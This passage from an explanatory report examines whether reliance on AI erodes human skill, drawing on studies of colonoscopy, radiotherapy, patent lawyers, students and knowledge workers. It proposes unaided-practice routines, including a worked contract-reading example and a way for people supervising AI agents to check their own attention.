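If doctors read a scan and write down their conclusion before seeing the AI's, they get some practice on every case, and the patient still gets the AI's help. The disagreements also show how often the doctor was right to keep their own conclusion, if something other than the AI establishes who was right. That record may be the most valuable part for someone who doubts their own judgment, as the physicist did.

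No study described here tested whether having doctors read a scan before seeing the AI's result maintains their skills and attention. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment on mammograms in which people found fewer cancers when they expected help from AI. This suggests that a doctor who knows AI will analyze the scan next may only glance at it. Scoring the first reading separately should help by giving the doctor more reason to read carefully.

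The time needed to read unaided before using the AI depends on the task. An extra minute per scan adds about eight hours a year for 500 scans. Colonoscopy is poorly suited to this because the AI works while the doctor is looking, so the doctor would have to inspect the bowel unaided and then again with the AI on. The experienced Norwegian doctors took a median of 9 minutes to withdraw the colonoscope. At that pace, a second inspection for 200 patients would add about 30 hours a year, and each patient would have a longer examination.

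Recorded cases avoid both problems. The doctor watches short clips, says whether each contains a growth and how sure she is, and then sees the answer. Of the four, only this one easily provides everything a good test needs: false alarms as well as hits, stated confidence, immediate feedback, and enough growths to tell a real change in performance from luck. Short bursts of this kind of practice helped in laboratory searches by Wolfe's team, but nobody knows whether the benefit carries over to live patients. Clips also can't teach a doctor to look behind a fold, because someone else is steering the instrument. Half an hour a month comes to six hours a year for each doctor, plus the time needed to collect the clips and have experts agree on the answers.

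Simulation can cover the whole task, including what to do when the AI stops working halfway through. Van de Sande and colleagues mention it as a way to practise with the AI off, but again give no evidence. Simulation takes the most staff time because somebody has to run it. Two half-days a year would take a doctor about eight hours, and the trainer at least as long. A simulated bowel may also lack the faint, flat growths that are hardest to see. Radiotherapy departments can instead plan a past patient's treatment again without the AI, which takes less staff time.

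| Form of practice | Evidence | Risk to patients | Staff time in the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-free sessions | Mixed and indirect: detection fell in Poland but held up in Japan | 4 to 16 patients a year with unfound adenomas | Almost none for colonoscopy; 31 hours a year for a weekly radiotherapy plan |
| Unaided reading first | No direct test; expecting AI's help may reduce effort | Low for scans; longer examinations in colonoscopy | 8 hours for 500 scans; 30 hours for 200 colonoscopies |
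| Recorded cases | Laboratory search tasks only | None directly | 6 hours a year per doctor, plus preparation |
| Simulation | Recommended, but not tested here | None directly | 8 hours a year per doctor, plus a trainer |

For colonoscopy, practicing on recorded cases looks like the best place to start, because it puts no patient at risk and the results show whether the practice is working. For scans and treatment plans, assessing the case before seeing the AI's output is easier to fit into the day. AI-free sessions make more sense where the AI adds little or where doctors will sometimes have to work without it.

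### Why one doctor's figures say little

A clinic might hope to skip special tests and simply watch each doctor's detection rate on AI-free days. The numbers are too small for that. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, at the usual 5% level of significance, the clinic needs this many colonoscopies in each period:

n = 7.85 × [0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776] / (0.284 − 0.224)² ≈ 820

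The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The term in brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the fall, so a fall half as large would need about four times as many cases.

Suppose a doctor does 250 colonoscopies a year, 25 of them without AI. She would need about 33 years to do 820 without AI, and another 33 for the second period. Even if she never used AI, each period would take more than three years.

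Her yearly figures could also mislead the clinic. If her true rate stayed at 28.4% and she did all 250 colonoscopies unaided, her measured rate would fall by six percentage points or more from one year to the next about one time in 15. Each year, at least one of 19 such doctors would probably appear to have lost a fifth of their ability through chance alone. A manager who retrained that doctor would then see the rate recover and would naturally credit the retraining.

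If the clinic pools the results of nineteen doctors who each do 25 unaided colonoscopies a year, it will have 475 a year. In under two years, or somewhat longer if the doctors' detection rates change by different amounts, that would be enough to detect a fall as large as the Polish one. It would not be enough to detect the 0.9-point gain that would make up for the AI-free sessions. A clinic starting from a detection rate of 30% would need roughly 40,000 colonoscopies in each period to do that, so only a large trial across many hospitals could. The clinic would learn more about a single doctor from an afternoon of testing on recorded cases containing fifty growths than from years of AI-free days.

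## Office and knowledge work without AI

An autopilot does one job for hours and usually sounds a warning when it disconnects. An AI assistant does a different job each time somebody asks, such as drafting a letter, writing code or answering a question. When it gets something wrong, there is often no alarm and no instrument to check it against. A false sentence about a contract looks much like a true one, and the mistake may be discovered months later or never. Code is a partial exception because it can fail a test, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct once it had passed its tests.

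Someone using an AI assistant can also decide before each request whether to try the problem herself first, a choice that a pilot following company policy rarely has. Unaided practice can therefore be as brief as writing down an answer before opening the assistant. It is easy to skip, since nobody else will notice.

Software that gives advice without being asked takes this choice away. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes one of another team's experiments, in which AI advice appeared automatically. People suspended judgement 35% of the time without AI and 1% with it. The researchers designed the questions so that the advice was almost always wrong. People may defer more or less readily to an assistant that is usually right.

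### Giving up after losing the assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people lose an AI assistant they have just been using. The three experiments lasted about 13 to 15 minutes each and involved 1,222 Americans recruited online.

In the first experiment, people worked through 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had an assistant based on GPT-5 for the first 12. The assistant already had the solutions, so people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then lost access to it without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they solved.

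The second experiment also used fractions, but began with a short test without AI. The third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The table shows how people did on the last three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
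| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a test first | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could meet that requirement by copying its answers. They excluded 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, so the AI group may have kept more people who were bad at fractions. In the second experiment, the researchers fixed this by using the early test to decide whom to exclude. The gap in solving shrank to six points, and the gap in skipping could easily have been chance (p = 0.24). Both gaps were clear in the third experiment.

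Giving up explains only part of the lower scores. People who had used AI also answered a smaller share of the problems they attempted correctly: 71% against 83% in the first experiment, 79% against 83% in the second and 83% against 90% in the third. They had also practised less, because the others had just spent ten minutes doing similar problems without AI.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the last three problems, while people who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so some of the differences probably come from the kind of person who makes each choice, rather than from the hints themselves. The 37 people who said they hadn't used the assistant at all solved 89%, compared with 77% for the group that never had it, although neither group had any help.

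Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant, so the effect may fade by the next morning or build up over months of daily use.

Other experiments found no such harm. In *Will AI democratize skills?*, Lombardi describes one in which people answered an email from an imaginary boss, half of them with an AI assistant. Everyone then explained their reasoning without AI. Those who had used it earlier did no worse, and the less educated among them kept some of their gains. *Coach not crutch* (2025) reports that people who practised writing with AI put in less effort but improved more on a test a day later.

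*Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?*, an article in National Law Review, describes its writers' experiment with about 100 law students. Those who had used AI to summarise legal sources later did better at applying them to a client's problem on their own. They had better summaries to build on, whereas a person who copies the answer to one fraction problem has nothing useful to bring to the next.

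### Less confident, less willing or waiting for help

People who skipped problems may have doubted that they could solve them. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who never work without AI don't learn what they are capable of, which makes them less likely to persist. But the researchers did not ask participants how confident they were, so the experiments offer no direct evidence for this explanation.

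Perhaps people didn't want to make the effort, since they earned the same either way and skipping was quicker. *The Capability Transfer* reports experiments in which the researchers paid some people for accuracy. Those people suspended judgement more often and were right more often. The researchers concluded that AI changes "willingness, not capacity". However, payment helped people with and without AI, and those with AI still suspended judgement much less often. Better incentives may therefore raise everyone's effort without removing the effect of the assistant.

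Liu and colleagues also suggest that people get used to an assistant answering in seconds, so a problem that takes two minutes by hand starts to feel unreasonably slow. This would explain why the effect appeared so quickly. People may also have been annoyed at losing the assistant, or hoped it would come back.

A few changes to the experiment would help distinguish these explanations. If people predicted their chance of solving each of the last problems, lower predictions in the AI group would be evidence of lower confidence. If the gap closed when people earned money for each correct answer, effort would be the better explanation. If it closed after a ten-minute break, or when people knew from the start that they would finish alone, a changed expectation would be the most likely cause.

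An employer should care why a worker struggles without AI, because the reason affects what will help. If she doubts herself, she needs to see her own successes, but if she has merely got used to instant answers, she may need only a few slow minutes before she settles down to work.

### What people report about their own thinking

In 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers about their use of AI. Workers who were more confident in AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in themselves reported more, according to *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human abilities.

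This resembles the earlier finding that people rely on automation when they trust it more than themselves, but a single survey cannot establish cause and effect. Confidence in AI might make people think less, or people who question its answers might find mistakes and lose confidence in it. The task could also explain both, since a worker may trust AI to tidy up meeting notes and see no need to think hard about them. The workers also rated their own critical thinking, and someone who accepts a wrong answer without noticing may believe that she thought about it.

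Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, came closer to measuring calibration. They surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months. The share who used AI every day rose from 52% in the first survey to 96% in the last. Each survey included four maths problems of increasing difficulty. People who used ChatGPT on a problem said whether they thought the solution was right and whether they could prove it.

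Accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest problem to 48% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, the share of people who believed their solution was right was almost 35 percentage points higher than the share who were right, and fewer people thought they could prove their solution than thought it was right. Asking about both is useful because someone may be sure of an answer without knowing how to check it, which is a problem if they supervise the work.

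These numbers are uncertain. Twenty-one people took part in the first survey, 36 in the second and 23 in the third. At least 15 of the 36 were new, and at least 13 of the 36 did not return for the third survey. A change between surveys may therefore reflect who answered rather than change in the people who stayed. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. The overconfidence figure may also compare different groups, since only ChatGPT users rated their confidence, while the accuracy figures seem to cover everyone who submitted an answer.

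Some young adults say they have lost confidence through using AI, as some of the radiotherapy staff did. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) collected written accounts from 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Participants described declining abilities and feelings of inadequacy, in themselves or in people they knew, but nobody tested whether the abilities had declined.

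### Three months with patent lawyers

The longest randomised trial described here involved patent lawyers doing their normal work. Autor (2025) set out the plan in advance in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*. A computer would randomly assign about two-thirds of the lawyers to receive training and an AI tool for drafting patents, which they could use in their daily work. The rest would do the test tasks in their traditional way. Both groups would draft part of a patent and correct sample drafts near the start and again three months later. Expert raters would score the work without knowing who had used AI.

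Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* reports on a trial of 133 lawyers at 11 American firms. Drafts by those using AI scored 0.34 standard deviations higher after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90. A gain of that size would lift an average lawyer above roughly 63% to 65% of those working without AI. The lawyers then reviewed a patent application without the tool. Those with at least seven years' experience did better if they had been in the AI group, while the juniors showed no average gain.

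The juniors produced better work with the tool for three months, but apparently learned nothing extra from it that showed up in an unaided review. They did not get worse, so this is not evidence of deskilling. The seniors may have learned from the tool because they knew enough to see why a suggestion was good or bad. An organisation could reasonably give juniors more unaided practice on this basis, but the trial did not test whether that would help them.

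The comparison between senior and junior lawyers also rests on few people. Only 91 of the 133 participants completed the whole trial. If they kept the planned ratio of two lawyers with AI to one without, and half were senior, about 15 senior lawyers worked without AI. Those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. Google funded the trial, six of its researchers worked on the paper, and no journal has reviewed it. According to La Gaceta's *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico*, the lawyers estimated that AI saved about ten minutes on a 112-minute task at first, but by 90 days the saving was no longer statistically clear.

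### Which routines have been tested

The most obviously appealing routine is to attempt the task before consulting the AI. Riva and colleagues recommend this where people are still building competence, but they present it as a proposal to test and warn that elsewhere it may only slow work down. They also describe an experiment with 199 adults in which making AI advice harder to accept without thinking reduced overreliance, though participants liked it less. The experiment measured immediate decisions, not changes in skill or attention over time.

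The law students provide a rough test of attempting a task before using AI. They all wrote a memo alone, then revised it with AI. Weak memos got better and strong ones often got worse. The researchers think AI may dilute careful reasoning. That is plausible, but regression to the mean could produce the same pattern, as it could at the Polish colonoscopy centres. Since nobody revised without AI, we can't tell how much of the change AI caused.

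The evidence for setting aside some AI-free tasks is less direct. In the fraction and reading experiments, people who had worked without AI did better than those who had used it when both groups worked without it a few minutes later. Riva and colleagues describe a similar result from a trial with 52 developers learning a new programming library. Those who worked without AI scored about 67% on a quiz, compared with 50% for those who used it. But these experiments compared people who had AI throughout the learning period with people who never had it. None tested whether one AI-free task a week helps an office worker who uses AI for everything else.

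Recording one's own answer before checking the AI's output leaves evidence of which answer was right, which attempting the task first without a record does not. It also guards against anchoring, the tendency to agree with a suggestion seen before forming one's own view, which Mitchell and colleagues list among the obstacles to good oversight. No experiment described here tested this practice as a regular routine.

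| Routine | What researchers have tested | What is still advice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt first, then consult | Adding friction reduced overreliance in one experiment; law students' revisions gave mixed results | That it maintains attention or confidence over months | Extra time on each task |
| AI-free tasks | Working unaided helped on unaided tests minutes later in some experiments, but not in others | That one task a week is enough | Slower or worse work on that task |
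| Compare with a recorded answer | Nothing directly | That it improves calibration and catches more AI errors | Somebody has to establish the right answer |

Asking for hints instead of answers has been tested more thoroughly than any of these, though mostly on students. Riva and colleagues describe a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in which unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised practice grades by 48% but lowered later exam grades by 17%. A version that gave hints avoided most of the loss. Asking for hints is a good way to learn with AI, but it isn't unaided practice and won't show people what they can do alone.

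These routines make it harder to finish the work. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, followed 20 professionals and found that ways of working that preserved people's understanding tended to reduce task completion. Experts more often broke the task into parts and reviewed the output critically, while novices more often copied and pasted. Employers who want novices to practise will have to assign them less work.

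### A weekly routine

Suppose an analyst, Maria, reads supplier contracts with the help of an AI assistant. One question matters a lot: can the supplier raise its prices without the company's consent? It has a yes-or-no answer, and a missed clause could stay hidden for a year. A week's practice might look like this:

1. Every day, Maria picks one contract by a fixed rule, such as the first to arrive after lunch, so that she can't choose easy ones.
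2. Before opening the assistant, she reads the contract for five minutes. She writes down her answer, the clause it rests on and how sure she is, from 50% (a guess) to 100%.
3. She then asks the assistant and records its answer without changing her own. For the real work, she can use whatever she has learned from both.
4. On Wednesday, she writes one contract summary entirely without AI, and a colleague marks it against a short checklist.
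5. On Friday, a senior colleague who has seen neither set of answers decides the five questions. Maria spends 15 minutes comparing the results and rereading the clauses she missed.

Here is an invented first week:

| Contract | Maria's answer | Her confidence | AI's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Yes | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Tuesday | No | 60% | Yes | No |
| Wednesday | Yes | 80% | No | No |
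| Thursday | No | 70% | No | No |
| Friday | Yes | 60% | No | Yes |

Maria's average confidence was 72%, and she got four out of five right, so her calibration score is 72 − 80 = −8 points. She and the assistant disagreed three times, and she was right twice. She was only 60% sure both times, so without a written record she might well have deferred to the assistant. On Wednesday she was 80% sure but wrong, so that contract is the one to reread.

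One week of results is weak evidence. Suppose that after four weeks she has been 70% confident on average and right in 16 cases out of 20. Someone whose true success rate was 70% would do at least that well about one time in four, so she may not be underconfident. If she gets 48 out of 60 right over 12 weeks with the same average confidence, that chance falls to about one in 18, and it is reasonable to tell her that she should trust her own reading more. Her record of disagreements will grow more slowly, because it gains a case only when she and the assistant differ.

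The daily readings take 25 minutes a week. If the summary takes an hour without AI and 40 minutes with it, writing it unaided adds 20 minutes, and Friday's comparison adds 15, for a total of an hour. The senior colleague spends perhaps 25 minutes deciding the answers and a few more marking the summary. That is a significant amount of time for a small team, which could start with one question and one person.

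Maria should be able to keep her individual record private. Riva and colleagues recommend using measures of unaided competence to monitor the organisation rather than to screen individuals. If a low score could keep her from being promoted, she would have a good reason to look at the assistant's answer first.

### People who supervise AI agents

An AI agent is software that carries out a series of steps by itself, such as searching files, editing them and running code. Its user often has to approve some of the steps. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that this arrangement wears people down.

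Mitchell and colleagues start from the fact that agents make mistakes that nobody can list in advance and that people won't reliably catch by looking only at the finished result. Somebody therefore has to follow the work as it happens, which takes attention and knowledge of the task. The rest of their argument is largely Bainbridge's point that automation erodes the abilities its supervisors need. They add that people who approve one routine step after another stop reading the steps closely. They want employers to preserve people's skills, rotate staff through supervisory work and teach them to recognise fatigue, and they want developers to design agents that are easier to follow.

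Much of the evidence comes from older automation and chatbots. There is less evidence on agents, and it is more recent. It includes developers' accounts of approving steps without paying attention, and research in which developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. These findings show that people sometimes supervise agents badly, but not that the same people used to do it better or that doing the work by hand would improve their supervision.

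Some evidence suggests that skill matters. In an evaluation of agents that Riva and colleagues summarise, the most skilled quarter of workers outperformed the agent alone in 74% of comparisons, and the least skilled quarter did so in 27%. The researchers judged skill from the same results, so the comparison is partly circular. Still, someone who can't do the task better than the agent will often struggle to correct it.

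Unaided practice can't solve every problem with supervising agents. Writing code by hand on Fridays won't help a person keep up with an agent that produces more in a minute than she can read in an hour, and it won't make repeated approval requests less monotonous. The remedy for those problems is to require fewer and more important approvals, or to delegate less.

An employer could test whether unaided practice helps people supervise an agent by having two groups oversee the same agent in a test environment. One group would also do some of the agent's tasks by hand each week. The employer would plant mistakes in the agent's work, then compare how many each group caught and how often each stopped the agent for no good reason.

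In the meantime, a developer can try a small version of Maria's routine. Before reading the agent's plan, she writes down which files she would change and what could go wrong. When the agent finishes, she compares her list with the files it changed and starts her review with any she didn't expect.
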